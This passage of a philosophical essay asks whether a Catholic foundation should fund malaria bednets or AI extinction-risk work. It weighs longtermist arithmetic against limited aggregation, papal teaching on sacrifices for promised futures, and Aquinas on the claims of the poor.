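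The bednets are less dramatic than Arthur's treatment because they spread their benefit among many people. If a $5 net protects two people, the $10 million protects four million. Saving 2,000 of them means that each person's risk of death falls by one in 2,000. The AI grant gives each of the 10<sup>17</sup> future people an improvement of one in ten billion, so a villager's claim is five million times as strong as a future person's.

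Curran uses a rule based on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to test whether such a small claim is relevant. A smaller claim is relevant to a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller loss to spare someone else the larger one. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but he would plainly be wrong to stay where he is. His tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to the child's large one.

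The AI grant fails the same test. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* puts the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive at about one in a million, so driving 80 metres carries a risk of roughly one in ten billion. It would be wrong to refuse to drive 80 metres to spare a stranger a one-in-2,000 risk of death. By Curran's test, then, the future people's claims don't count, however many of them there are.

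She reaches this result even though she assumes that future people have the same kind of claim as anyone else. A trustee can therefore still buy the nets without accepting that possible people lack claims. Longtermists can't avoid the result by arguing that an AI catastrophe is likely. If the chance of takeover is 10 percent but the foundation's grant lowers it by only one in ten billion, each person's claim on the grant is still based on that one-in-ten-billion reduction.

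### Does it matter when the trustees judge the claims?

The figure of one in 2,000 measures a villager's claim before anyone knows who will catch malaria. Philosophers call this the *ex ante* view. The trustees could instead take the *ex post* view and consider the people who would die under each choice, whoever they turn out to be. The trustees can be nearly certain that about 2,000 people will die without nets, so on this view those people have a claim to be saved from almost certain death.

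Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, prefers the *ex ante* view because of an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails one child in a hundred, and nobody can know which. Vaccine B kills the 10,000 children who have a known gene and protects the rest. Either way 10,000 children die, so someone who considers only the final losses sees no difference. Before the vaccination, though, every child has a 99 percent chance of surviving with A, while 10,000 particular children are certain to die with B. Most people think this is a good reason to choose A.

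The *ex ante* view is less helpful to defenders of bednets. Suppose a girl will certainly die of a rare disease without treatment that costs $10 million. Her claim is 2,000 times as strong as that of any villager who needs a net, so a fully non-aggregative trustee would treat her instead of buying nets and let 2,000 people die of malaria. Limited aggregation may avoid this, because a person might be permitted to refuse a one-in-2,000 risk of death even to save a stranger. If so, the villagers' claims are relevant and together outweigh hers. The case is easier on the *ex post* view, since 2,000 people have claims about as strong as the girl's.

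But a trustee who adopts the *ex post* view for this reason may still seem to have grounds to side with the longtermist. If the AI grant saves ten million lives in expectation, ten million people would seem to have claims to be saved from death, against 2,000 for the nets. Curran replies that this confuses the expected number of deaths with the number anyone should expect. Malaria strikes people more or less independently, so the trustees can expect the nets to save about 2,000. Extinction happens to everyone or to no one, so the AI grant has no likely outcome in which it saves ten million people. It almost certainly saves nobody, and there is a one-in-ten-billion chance that it makes possible all 10<sup>17</sup> lives.

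She therefore discounts each person's claim by how unlikely the grant is to make the difference, before asking whether the claim is relevant. After the discount, each future person again has a one-in-ten-billion claim, far too weak to compete with the claim of someone facing nearly certain death. So the *ex post* view also implies that the trustees should buy nets.

The outcome now depends on whether the trustees ask about relevance before or after discounting. If they ask before, they compare a whole life with a whole life, and the future people's claims are plainly relevant. The trustees can then discount those claims, add them up to ten million, and fund the AI group. Curran answers with the case of a new flight path over a remote island where one person lives. It would save many travelers time but give the islander a minute risk of being killed by a falling plane. If relevance comes first,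 no amount of saved time is relevant to a death, and the planes may never fly there. A rule against imposing any risk of death for the sake of convenience, however tiny the risk, would forbid most of ordinary life, including driving to the shops.

This seems to be common sense about risk, and it gives the trustees a good reason to discount first. It also shows how much the result depends on a technical choice that no church document considers.

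### Do high stakes override a villager's claim?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that other duties give way when enough is at stake, and Heikkinen thinks their argument fails here. The principle is attractive in examples where individuals have large claims, such as lying to a murderer to save ten people. Each of the ten stands to lose far more than the murderer does by hearing a lie. Heikkinen contrasts this with letting one person die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever has a broken nail. The total at stake might be enormous, but it consists entirely of trivial claims, and many people would deny that it changes what they ought to do.

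One of Heikkinen's examples resembles the foundation's choice. Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to extremely poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The first donation would help about a thousand households for certain, while the second would give a vast number of people a tiny chance of a large benefit. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views that limit aggregation favor giving to GiveDirectly.

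Heikkinen adds that even if bringing people into existence benefits them, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of freeing someone from extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then resemble a fund that treats a million minor ailments while one patient dies. This comparison is weaker than the argument from probability, because existence includes every good thing in a person's life. It seems odd to rank it below an escape from poverty, which is good largely because of the life it allows. A safer objection is that someone who never exists has no claim.

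The longtermists' example of the wartime soldier, whose enlistment makes almost no difference to any other particular person, doesn't rebut Heikkinen's argument either. People who limit aggregation can accept that small benefits create duties when nobody has a much stronger competing claim. For example, someone may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means walking past a person who is bleeding to death.

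Heikkinen concedes that the strongest individual claim does not always take priority, which matters a great deal when the numbers are very large. If it did, rescuers would have to save one identified person rather than any number of people whom nobody could yet identify. Frick therefore treats individual claims as only part of what makes an act right, and Heikkinen follows him. To keep Sarah's case clear, Heikkinen stipulates that the AI donation has a higher expected value than the cash, but not overwhelmingly so.

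The trustees have no such assurance. On the starting figures the AI grant is 5,000 times as good as the nets, and on others it is 50 billion times as good. If totals count alongside individual claims, and their importance grows without limit, a large enough total will outweigh those claims. This mixed view may preserve the priority for the poor at larger numbers than a simple multiplier does, but it is open to the same objection. To keep that priority for every *N*, the trustees must either refuse to let tiny claims add up against a life or limit how much the total can matter.

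### What does refusing to add cost?

Curran acknowledges that the strict refusal has the unwelcome consequence of counting against much of what governments do to prepare for natural disasters. A flood barrier may improve each resident's chance of survival only very slightly in a large city, and it may never hold back a flood. If the money could save ten patients for certain, someone who applied Curran's reasoning consistently would not build the barrier. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently require the bystander to stop the train and also permit preparing for such catastrophes.

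The answer may also depend on how much money we consider at once. Suppose a group of governments could lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 1,000. Each person's claim on that program would be twice as strong as a villager's claim to a net. If the governments divided it into a million small grants, each grant would look negligible on its own. A rule that approves a program as a whole but condemns every part of it is awkward. In Effective Thesis' *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, an interview about Heikkinen's thesis, Heikkinen very tentatively suggests treating strong longtermism as a guide for institutions rather than for individual morality. A private foundation falls somewhere between the two.

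Wilkinson defends longtermism with a series of impossibility results. They show that anyone who would reject it whatever the facts about the future must give up other principles they probably want to keep. He suspects that giving up those principles is worse than accepting longtermism, and thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts. The trustees can do that too. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 percent a century, the AI grant is worth 100 lives, the break-even weight is only 0.05, and the nets are the better choice even without any priority for the poor. But a trustee who thinks the poor have a claim in justice may want a reason that would hold even if the estimate of the risk changed.

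Philosophers who start from contractualism already have a reason to keep the priority for the poor when the numbers are very large. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and they test the rules by considering individuals' complaints one at a time. Curran's chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* concludes that this view is largely incompatible with longtermism. The research organization Rethink Priorities likewise finds that contractualism generally favors helping very poor living people over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value.

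### Is the common good a sum?

Catholic teaching is closer here to the contractualists than to views that maximize a total. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (58, 60 and 61), Leo XIV (2026) teaches that each person matters individually and that the common good is not the sum of individual interests. *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a short guide to the encyclical, quotes his statement that dignity "belongs to every human being simply by virtue of their existence". It describes the common good as a matter of relationships, which agrees with the Second Vatican Council's definition of it as the social conditions that let people and groups flourish.

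These passages give the trustees a good reason not to treat 10<sup>17</sup> small improvements as one enormous claim. If a villager matters as a person rather than as an entry in a total, the trustees owe her a reason that she could weigh against what someone else stands to lose, not just a higher sum. And if people have dignity because they exist, dignity doesn't obviously support claims by people who will never exist, although Leo was not discussing them.

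But the passages do not forbid counting. A Catholic doctor with one dose that could save either one patient or five smaller patients may give it to the five without treating anyone as a mere number, because each of the five has as much at stake as the one. And even if the common good is more than a sum, it does not always favor people alive now. Extinction would end every family, parish and city, and a longtermist could fairly say that this would destroy the conditions for anyone's flourishing. So Leo's teaching fits limited aggregation better than it fits a multiplier or strict priority, but that does not mean he has endorsed it.

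### Rules that numbers cannot outweigh

The option's other demands concern how the trustees decide. They must consider the choice from the standpoint of the poor, ask how each grant would affect them, and give them a part in the decision. These demands don't assign weights, so a large *N* can't outweigh them. Just as a court must hear the defendant even when the evidence is overwhelming, the trustees can't cancel a meeting with the villagers on the grounds that 10<sup>17</sup> future people outnumber them.

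Giving the poor a fair hearing doesn't determine the decision, though. From a villager's standpoint, the net offers her child a far larger benefit than the AI grant does. That is a strong reason to buy it, but she may also care whether her grandchildren will ever live. The test of impact is rather like an environmental review, in which an agency has to publish the damage a dam would do before deciding whether to build it. The trustees would have to record that choosing the AI group means about 2,000 more deaths from malaria, and justify that choice, but the test doesn't specify what would count as a sufficient justification.

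Participation could produce either result. If villagers had half the seats on the board, they might vote for nets, or they might be persuaded that AI threatens everyone. A longtermist could ask for seats for future people too, and could argue that if seats were allotted by population, future people would take them all. But a right to take part doesn't entitle a group to seats in proportion to its size, and someone who spoke for future people would need to persuade the villagers rather than outvote them.

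Of these rules, limited aggregation comes closest to the claim from urgent need, because it depends on what each person stands to lose. It can also hold however large the future population is, provided the trustees discount for risk before they compare claims and don't also weigh the total separately. It would rule out some disaster planning that a Catholic government would want to fund, so the trustees may prefer to apply it to grants like this one and not to public policy. The demands about standpoint, impact and participation apply whichever rule they choose.

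| Rule | Verdict on the $10 million | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finite weight | Nets if the weight is above 5,000, otherwise AI | A larger future overtakes any fixed weight |
| Strict priority | Nets, for any number of possible people | Nothing else gets money while basic needs are unmet |
| Limited aggregation, *ex ante* | Nets | May favor one identified patient over many unidentified ones |
| Limited aggregation, *ex post*, discounting first | Nets | Counts against much disaster planning |
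| Limited aggregation, *ex post*, relevance first | AI | Forbids tiny risks of death for the sake of convenience |
| Standpoint, impact test and participation | None by themselves | The trustees still need a way to rank the grants |

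## May the poor be asked to bear costs for a better future?

If the trustees fund the AI group, about 2,000 people whom the nets would have saved will die of malaria. The trustees lose nothing themselves, and nearly all the people who might gain do not exist yet. Governments, revolutionaries and economists have often asked poor people to make sacrifices for a future that others would enjoy. Catholic writers have grown suspicious of such requests, partly because the promised future often fails to arrive and partly because the people who promise it rarely make those sacrifices themselves.

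### What popes have said about promised futures

The harshest statement comes from Benedict XVI (2005), who was answering a Marxist argument against charity in his first encyclical, *Deus caritas est*. The argument was that a soup kitchen delays the revolution that would end poverty by making an unjust system easier to bear, so a consistent revolutionary should let people go hungry. Benedict called this an inhuman philosophy, in which "People of the present are sacrificed to the moloch of the future". (In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is the god to whom parents burned their children.) He added that it was doubtful at best whether this future would ever come.

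A longtermist thinks the nets do good and would be glad if another donor bought them, whereas the revolutionary would be sorry. But Benedict's complaint about doubt applies more strongly to the longtermist, because many Marxists thought the revolution was bound to come, while the AI grant has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making any difference.

The passage is about the Church's own charities, such as Caritas. Benedict wanted them to meet immediate needs like hunger and sickness, but he also allowed them to plan ahead, so they did not have to spend every dollar on the nearest person in need. Elsewhere in the encyclical he treats the just ordering of society as mainly a task for politics and for lay people active in it. Spending on AI policy would therefore be harder to defend for a diocesan relief agency than for a foundation run by lay trustees.

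In *Magnifica humanitas* (117), Leo XIV warns that people may begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress. He is writing specifically about transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, and about posthumanists who hope that humanity will surpass itself. He fears that people who see human beings as something to perfect will come to think some lives less worthy, and will make the most vulnerable bear the burden of improving the species.

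Some longtermists are vulnerable to this criticism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary points out that Bostrom thinks a change in human biology may be key to avoiding catastrophe, and that Ord is wary of preserving humanity forever as it is now. But the AI group in the example wants to keep humanity alive, not redesign it. Its staff could quote Leo's statement (126) that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", since an AI takeover might do that.

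*Dilexi te*, which the Vatican (2025) published seven months before Leo signed the encyclical, comes closer to addressing the trustees' choice. In it, Leo criticizes theories that justify waiting for market forces to solve everything, and answers that we must respect human dignity "today, not tomorrow" (92). In the next paragraph he describes an economy in which the masses must make sacrifices to serve the powerful, while the poor get a few drops that trickle down until the next crisis. Later he criticizes people who consider time spent on the poor wasted and would rather care for the rich, the influential and professionals, hoping that the influential will find real solutions (114). He is writing about pastoral work, but a trustee who proposes to pay well-educated researchers instead of protecting villagers uses similar reasoning.

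In all these passages the popes criticize people who neglect or burden the poor while promising something better. None of the passages deals with a danger that would kill the poor along with everyone else. "Today, not tomorrow" also allows prevention. A nurse who vaccinates a child against measles respects the child's dignity today, even if the child might never have caught it.

### Pyramids and idols

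Peter Berger, a Lutheran sociologist, made a similar case against both capitalist and socialist planners in *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974). He compared Brazil, where the generals wanted rapid growth, with Mao's China. He thought both governments were sacrificing at least a generation, in Brazil mostly to hunger and disease and in China to terror. In his view, intellectuals in both countries had supplied a theory that made this seem necessary. He took his title from the great pyramid at Cholula in Mexico, where, by his account, priests taught that the universe would fall apart unless the gods received human blood.

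The comparison is uncomfortable for a longtermist, because the priests were also asking some people to die so that the world would not end. The priests had no evidence for their theory, and Berger thought modern planners usually had much less than they believed. Because the pain planners cause is certain while the benefit is only predicted, he asked policymakers to use a "calculus of pain", counting the suffering a policy causes, and a "calculus of meaning", considering whether it respects the values of the people who have to live with it. By his standards, the trustees should begin with the 2,000 deaths, which they can predict fairly well, and be wary of a benefit that depends on a chain of guesses.

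In a review also titled *Pyramids of Sacrifice*, the development ethicist Denis Goulet admired Berger's moral courage but thought several flaws kept the book from greatness. One weakness became clearer later, when South Korea and Taiwan grew rich and most of their poor people shared in the gains. In 1986 Berger published a defense of capitalism that drew heavily on their success. China grew too, but that hardly vindicates the sacrifices Berger had condemned. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, and the long boom began only after Mao's successors had abandoned his policies. A promised future can arrive even if the sacrifice did not help bring it about. Likewise, humanity may survive the arrival of advanced AI for reasons unrelated to the foundation's $10 million.

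Liberation theologians went further than Berger and called the demand for sacrifice idolatry. Franz Hinkelammert, a German-born economist who worked in Chile and Costa Rica, developed the idea with Hugo Assmann, and Sung has carried it on. Sung explains that people come to see an act they would normally condemn, such as killing someone or ignoring the suffering of the poor, as good when a god demands it as a sacrifice and promises a reward. He thinks defenders of the free market treat the market as such a god. They deny that it needs outside correction, expect prosperity as the reward, and accept the loss of people who cannot compete. For Assmann, no reward could justify this, because "the victims are innocent".

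Critics have noticed something like the same reversal in longtermism. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who work on AI ethics, say that people who object to putting the far future before present suffering are often told they have a "present bias". This treats compassion as a mistake in reasoning. Sung's further point that idols never stop demanding sacrifices also applies, because if 10<sup>24</sup> future lives justify letting 2,000 villagers die this year, they justify letting another 2,000 die next year.

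But Hinkelammert, Assmann and Sung accepted that a large society needs markets to run its economy, and they criticized people who make the market absolute. Liberation theologians also cared about the future. Sung quotes the Lutheran biblical scholar Milton Schwantes, who called the Bible a book "for militating for the future". By their reasoning, funding AI-risk work is not idolatry, though holding that no amount of present suffering could ever count against it would be.

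### Who gives something up, and who chooses?

In *Magnifica humanitas* (75), Leo also writes that solidarity requires the ability to forgo immediate benefits so that others will have opportunities later. A longtermist could quote this in favor of the AI grant. But in the same sentence Leo asks for a modest way of life and a willingness to challenge "habits and privileges" that prevent others from living with dignity. He is describing a virtue, which people practice by giving up their own comforts. A donor who sells a holiday home and gives the money to the AI group does this, but trustees who pass over the villagers do not, because the villagers are the ones who go without. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty has the same limitation, because it considers only sacrifices made by the person who acts.

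Leo writes that progress is not true progress if it moves costs onto the most disadvantaged communities or worsens the living conditions of future generations (84). He also criticizes politicians who give up a long-term perspective for short-term calculations (63). He would want the trustees to consider the future, but he would also ask who was sacrificing for it.

Poor people make sacrifices for the future all the time. A farmer in Malawi keeps back seed in the hungry months before the harvest, although her family could eat it, and her neighbor sells a goat to pay school fees. If an official seized the seed to help pay for a dam that would benefit the farmer's grandchildren, she would have a complaint even if the dam was a good investment and she would have agreed had he asked. Sung recalls that Latin American dictatorships tortured or killed many of the Christians who had taken up the cause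 of the poor. These Christians had chosen to take such risks for a future they might not live to see.

Consent is less straightforward when a whole village decides and some families vote against, or when people agree only because they need to eat. The villagers who would lose the nets have neither agreed nor refused. Leo wants decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect, so that nobody is "presented with decisions that have already been taken" (70). The trustees could at least ask the villagers before deciding. Some adults might be willing to go without nets, particularly if they thought AI threatened their grandchildren. But nets mainly save young children, and a parent could hardly agree on a child's behalf to an extra one-in-2,000 risk of death for such a remote benefit.

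### Three acts with the same arithmetic

Suppose three foundations each give the AI group $10 million. The first raises the money by seizing and selling farmland, and 2,000 of the people it drives out die of hunger and disease. The second has supplied nets to a district for ten years and cancels the next shipment to free up the money, and 2,000 people die of malaria. The third receives an unexpected bequest and gives it to the AI group instead of the net charity, and 2,000 people die whom the nets would have saved. Each gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion.

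Someone who only adds up outcomes will see little difference between the three cases, apart from side effects such as a loss of trust. Most people see a large difference, because the foundation that seized the land harmed the poor, the one that canceled the shipment withdrew help they relied on, and the one with the bequest gave new money to another cause. Longtermists mostly recommend the last, though their critics often write as if they recommended all three.

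### Does longtermism permit harming people?

Crary's most serious charge is that longtermism would justify steps that led to the suffering and death of millions in the near term. If cutting the risk of extinction by even a fraction of a percentage point would be a massive moral achievement, she argues, it would justify "almost any means". She acknowledges that some longtermists oppose such steps, but she finds frighteningly few safeguards in their thinking. In a note, she refers to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asks what governments might have to do if new technology made it easy for one person to destroy civilization. One possibility he discusses is constant surveillance of everyone.

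Longtermists reply that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks calculations that seem to favor violating someone's rights for a distant benefit are almost always mistaken in practice, and that harming people is plausibly wrong even when it would have the best results. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise warns readers not to think that high stakes allow them to do whatever it takes. Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about duty to choices that break no serious moral prohibition.

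This is a good answer to the accusation that longtermists must approve of atrocities, but it gives less assurance that its safeguards will protect people. Many philosophers who believe in rights think a right can be overridden when enough is at stake, so that the police may break an innocent man's arm if nothing else will save a city. If the threshold for overriding a right is finite, a future of 10<sup>24</sup> people will exceed it, just as it outweighs any fixed weight given to the poor. MacAskill's point about mistaken calculations protects people only if whoever is calculating is modest about their own accuracy.

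Catholic teaching offers firmer protection. In *Humanae vitae*, Paul VI repeated the rule from the letter to the Romans that nobody may do evil so that good may come of it. John Paul II devoted much of his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis splendor* to acts that are wrong whatever their results. If a longtermist accepted this rule, no number of future people could justify breaking it. But the rule covers only harm chosen as an end or a means. Catholic moralists permit some harmful side effects if the good is proportionate, and a longtermist could say that ten million expected lives would justify almost any side effect. Leo's objection to shifting costs onto disadvantaged communities gives the trustees a reason to resist this argument, although he does not say how much is too much.

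Most AI-risk work, such as testing models, writing papers and advising legislators, harms nobody in a poor country. But *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labeling descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, so that OpenAI could teach ChatGPT to avoid such material. Workers who spoke to the magazine said the job had scarred them mentally. They had agreed to do the work, but their poverty made it hard to refuse. The aim was to make a product safer, not to prevent extinction, but anyone who trains AI on human judgments could make the same arrangement.

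Laws that slow AI down can also keep others from helping the poor. Suppose a government delays a powerful model for two years, and the model would have found a better malaria drug. The government has taken nothing from the patients, but it has stopped someone else from helping them, which seems worse than not helping. Drug regulators cause similar delays whenever they ask for another trial. People generally accept these delays because the trial protects the same patients who wait for the drug. The same defense applies to AI rules if malaria patients share the danger that the rules are meant to reduce. It is much weaker if nearly all the benefit goes to people who may never exist.

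### Stopping help that people rely on

A foundation that withdraws help can leave people worse off than if it had never helped them. Mosquito nets wear out after about three years. People develop some immunity to malaria by catching it repeatedly, and those protected by nets develop less, so a village may be in more danger for a while after the supply of nets stops than it was before the nets came. The country's government may also have spent its health budget on something else because a donor was paying for nets. In a 2012 review, Justin Cohen and colleagues counted 75 resurgences of malaria since the 1930s and traced most of them at least partly to weaker control programs.

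Benedict tells the Church's charity workers to commit themselves to continuing care, and a foundation that encouraged a village to rely on it has taken on something like that commitment. The foundation need not pay forever, since its trustees could give three years' notice, find another donor, or train the district to buy its own nets. If they withdraw without doing any of this, their withdrawal starts to look like harm.

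A foundation could keep buying nets and fund the AI-risk group only from new income, but strong longtermism gives it little reason to do so. If the AI grant is 5,000 times as good as the nets, it is also better than the nets the foundation already pays for, even after counting the extra deaths caused by ending that funding abruptly. A trustee who wants to protect existing programs needs some other principle, such as loyalty to the people who depend on them.

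In 2025 the United States government canceled most of its foreign aid programs. This was the largest recent withdrawal of aid, and it had nothing to do with longtermism. Such decisions also affect what a foundation with new money ought to do, because a village that has just lost one donor depends more on whoever might replace it.

### New money for another cause

Kaspersen and Wallach ask who should make sacrifices for the future, how large they should be, and who gets to decide. They imagine a proposal to spend a quarter of all human resources on defense against asteroids, with governments ordering universities to track asteroids and requisitioning factories to make missile parts. They call this absurd, but they think the world should spend something on the danger and admit that the right amount is not obvious. They also point out that money spent on future pandemics cannot treat today's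 preventable diseases. The same is true of money spent on a school or an orchestra, so this alone cannot make AI-risk work wrong, but it does mean that poor people can lose out because of a grant even though nobody has done anything to them.

Kaspersen and Wallach also suspect the motives of some people who fund this work. They ask readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and could wipe out humanity later. He funds thinkers who worry about extinction in order to draw the attention of the public and regulators away from the present harm. Kaspersen and Wallach think this strategy is particularly evident in AI, but they name no donor who has used it. It would also be risky, since a government that believed AI could kill everyone would have more reason to regulate it. And the danger may be real whatever the donor's motives. The suspicion is more relevant to the question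 of who decides which dangers matter. If rich donors decide, and poor people go without help as a result, the arrangement begins to resemble the one Leo criticizes in *Dilexi te*, in which the masses make sacrifices to serve the powerful.

Crary adds that a foundation's money is partly public, because tax exemptions for large charities reduce the public funds that voters can decide how to spend. She also argues that longtermists draw attention away from current misery and the economic arrangements that cause it. She cites Beckstead's comparison of lives in rich and poor countries, and MacAskill and Ord's interest in whether global heating would kill everyone or "only" billions. But buying the nets would not satisfy her, because she thinks effective altruists' work on poverty also leaves its causes alone. Sung has a similar view of reforms that accept the economic system.

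Sung gives liberation theologians a reason to distrust the distinction between harming people and giving to others instead. He writes that a dictatorship kills people directly and the free market kills them indirectly, by not allowing the poor to live, and he holds both responsible for the deaths. The distinction may also offer little comfort to a villager whose child died of malaria after the trustees gave their money to someone else.

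Catholic teaching on property presents a similar problem. In *Magnifica humanitas* (66), Leo repeats Francis's statement that solidarity means "to restore to the poor what belongs to them". He also insists that the social function of property is a doctrine of the Church and not just a theological opinion. If part of the $10 million already belongs to people in extreme need, trustees who give that part to the AI group are giving away those people's money.

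That would go too far if it meant that particular villagers owned the foundation's money. Aquinas accepted that people in urgent need have a claim on others' property, but he also observed that the needy are many and the same goods cannot help them all. He therefore let owners decide how to use what they have to help people in need. The trustees have this kind of discretion, so they can fund a maternity ward instead of nets without robbing anyone. But they may choose only among people in need. That group can include people whom an AI catastrophe would kill, but not the possible people who account for nearly all of the grant's expected benefit.

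## Does preventing extinction outrank helping the poor on Catholic grounds?

Even if possible people have no claims, extinction could still be a wrong against God, who gave humanity its purpose. Riedener develops this idea from Aquinas, and his argument doesn't require adding up future lives. He also concludes that lowering the risk of extinction isn't a form of charity, so Christians may not set it against what they give to the poor. If he is right, the trustees might have to put the AI group first even if humanity's future is short.

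### Three reasons from Aquinas

Aquinas thought people could learn part of God's plan for them from their natural inclinations to stay alive, to have and bring up children, and to know the truth about God. Priests and nuns may remain celibate because Aquinas assigned the duty of continuing the species to "the multitude" rather than to each person. If humanity destroyed itself, the multitude would permanently fail in that duty. People would also lose every other way of fulfilling their nature in this life.

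In the version of his paper in Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer's *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), Riedener argues that species, unlike individuals, do not age, so nothing in nature marks a time for humanity to end. This answers the possible objection that death is natural too, and that a dying man may refuse burdensome treatment. Measures to prevent extinction, such as peace treaties and safety tests, are also not much like a ventilator.

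Self-destruction would also be an act of pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin because the proud person resists God instead of giving in to weakness. If nuclear weapons, an engineered virus or AI killed everyone, it would probably be because people had overestimated their control over what they made. They would also have made a decision about life and death that belongs to God alone. Riedener thinks the decision belongs to God whether it involves killing people or preventing them from coming into existence.

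His remaining reason is that extinction would deprive the universe of its most valuable bodily creatures. Aquinas held that human beings have this status because their intellect makes them images of God. A utilitarian thinks a world of flourishing societies is better only in degree than a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, but for Aquinas the difference is one of kind, because no lizard can know God.

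It makes little difference to this argument whether 10<sup>17</sup> people are still to come or only 30 billion. Riedener does call extinction a life-and-death decision on an astronomical scale, but making such a decision would be prideful on a small scale too. Thorstad's point that later centuries will bring their own dangers is also much weaker here, because each generation has to make sure that it doesn't cause extinction.

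The argument applies less clearly to AI than to nuclear war. Riedener sets aside cases in which another intelligence replaces humanity, and an AI that killed everyone might carry on by itself. If it could reason, perhaps something like an image of God would remain. Riedener leaves open whether the universe would then have lost its most valuable part or gained a better one. Leo insists that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", which suggests that he would not consider this an open question. Either way, the charge of pride seems at least as strong when people build their own replacement by accident.

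### Why Riedener doesn't weigh extinction against charity

The Catholic rule about harmful side effects, now called the doctrine of double effect, goes back to Aquinas, who used it to explain why someone may kill in self-defense. It permits such harm only if the good achieved is proportionate and there is no less harmful way to achieve it. Riedener argues that an AI company isn't excused just because it doesn't intend to kill anyone, since the same is true of a driver who speeds over a crosswalk to reach a faculty meeting on time. Aquinas held that a person who kills through a lack of "due care" is in a sense guilty of homicide. Safety research and treaties would reduce the danger while preserving most of the technology's promised benefits, so Riedener thinks that developing AI without them is like speeding over the crosswalk.

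Riedener then considers the objection that Christians owe more to people near at hand. Aquinas taught that we should love those more closely connected to us more. Riedener replies that this partiality applies to charity, whereas avoiding extinction is a perfect negative duty, like the duty not to kill. The duty to give is usually imperfect, so the giver can choose when, how much and to whom. Giving generously to a hospital doesn't entitle anyone to run over a pedestrian. In the same way, he argues, Christians can't make up for neglecting the risk of extinction by doing more for the poor. They have reason to reduce that risk even if this "will considerably constrain" their resources for ordinary charity.

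If this duty binds the trustees, they would not be weighing benefits at all, so giving extra weight to the poor could not change their decision. Riedener forbids lying, stealing or killing to prevent extinction. Declining to buy nets does not seem to be any of these, but several of the Church's most authoritative writers describe refusing to help the poor as both theft and killing.

### The poor have a strict claim too

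Aquinas writes in *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, that whatever some people have in superabundance is due, by natural law, to the support of the poor. The Second Vatican Council cited this article for its rule that people in extreme need may take what they need from the riches of others. Aquinas reasons that need makes what they take their own, so taking it isn't theft. He adds that someone else may take it for them. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (Bierson and Sigourney, 2023) defends this view as more than a convenient exception to the rule against theft, arguing that a plausible theory of property has to recognize a basic sense in which things belong to the people who need them.

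The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* quotes a harsher statement by John Chrysostom, a fourth-century bishop, that not letting the poor share in our goods is "to steal from them and deprive them of life". It also quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who wrote that people who help the needy are "paying a debt of justice". In *Gaudium et spes* (1965), the council's bishops repeat an old saying about a man dying of hunger: "if you have not fed him, you have killed him". They add that people must help the poor with more than their surplus, and in a note they quote John XXIII, who told Christians to measure that surplus by the needs of others.

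Taken literally, the saying would abolish the difference between killing someone and letting him die, but Catholic moralists keep that distinction. They condemn giving a patient a lethal injection but let doctors stop a treatment that has become too burdensome. The bishops themselves called the saying an aphorism and asked people to give according to their ability.

Still, the Catechism makes it hard to rank the two duties as Riedener does. Under the commandment against killing, it forbids in one sentence both "exposing someone to mortal danger without grave reason" and "refusing assistance to a person in danger". A reckless AI company might violate the first prohibition, and a foundation that ignored dying villagers might violate the second. Only the first has an exception for grave reasons, so the duty about risk is hardly the stricter one. Catholic Moral Theology's *Catechism Commentary*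 observes that people tend to discuss wrongful omissions in connection with euthanasia, although the principle applies much more widely.

It is less certain that this strict claim covers bednets. Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae*, holds that withholding alms is a mortal sin when the need is evident and urgent, nobody else is likely to help, and the giver has more than he needs. Later theologians reserved the term "extreme need" for people who will probably die without immediate help. A girl with severe malaria and no money for drugs is in extreme need. A villager whose risk of death would fall by one in 2,000 if she had a net is in serious need, but probably not extreme need. The strictest obligation therefore applies more clearly to treatment than to prevention, which is awkward if nets save more lives for the same money. But the trustees hold $10 million that they don't need for themselves,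 and although Aquinas gives owners discretion, they must still help someone.

In the same passage Aquinas says that a giver need not consider every case that might occur in the future, because Jesus told his followers not to think about tomorrow. Aquinas wanted to stop people from hoarding against their own possible misfortunes, and he would hardly have praised someone who neglected the safety of others. A critic of longtermism could quote the passage, but it would be weak support.

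### Whose duty is it?

Even if the ban on causing extinction is absolute, the trustees aren't breaking it, because they aren't building a dangerous AI. John Paul II explained in *Veritatis splendor* that negative commandments bind everyone at all times, partly because a person can always refrain. The trustees can obey the ban and still buy nets. Giving $10 million to the AI group is a positive act, and Riedener makes such acts part of the duty by changing it slightly, from not causing our own extinction to ensuring, or making it more likely, that we don't cause it.

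The change looks natural because "we" means humanity, so anyone who helps prevent extinction seems to be fulfilling humanity's duty not to cause it. But the executives, engineers and investors of AI companies, and the governments that regulate them, have much more control over the danger than the trustees do. A pedestrian who pays for a crossing guard does a good thing, but she isn't fulfilling the driver's duty not to run people over. If she sees a drunk man about to drive off in a bus, she should take his keys, but that is a duty to rescue people, like the duty to feed someone who is starving, and she would have to compare it with other rescues she could make.

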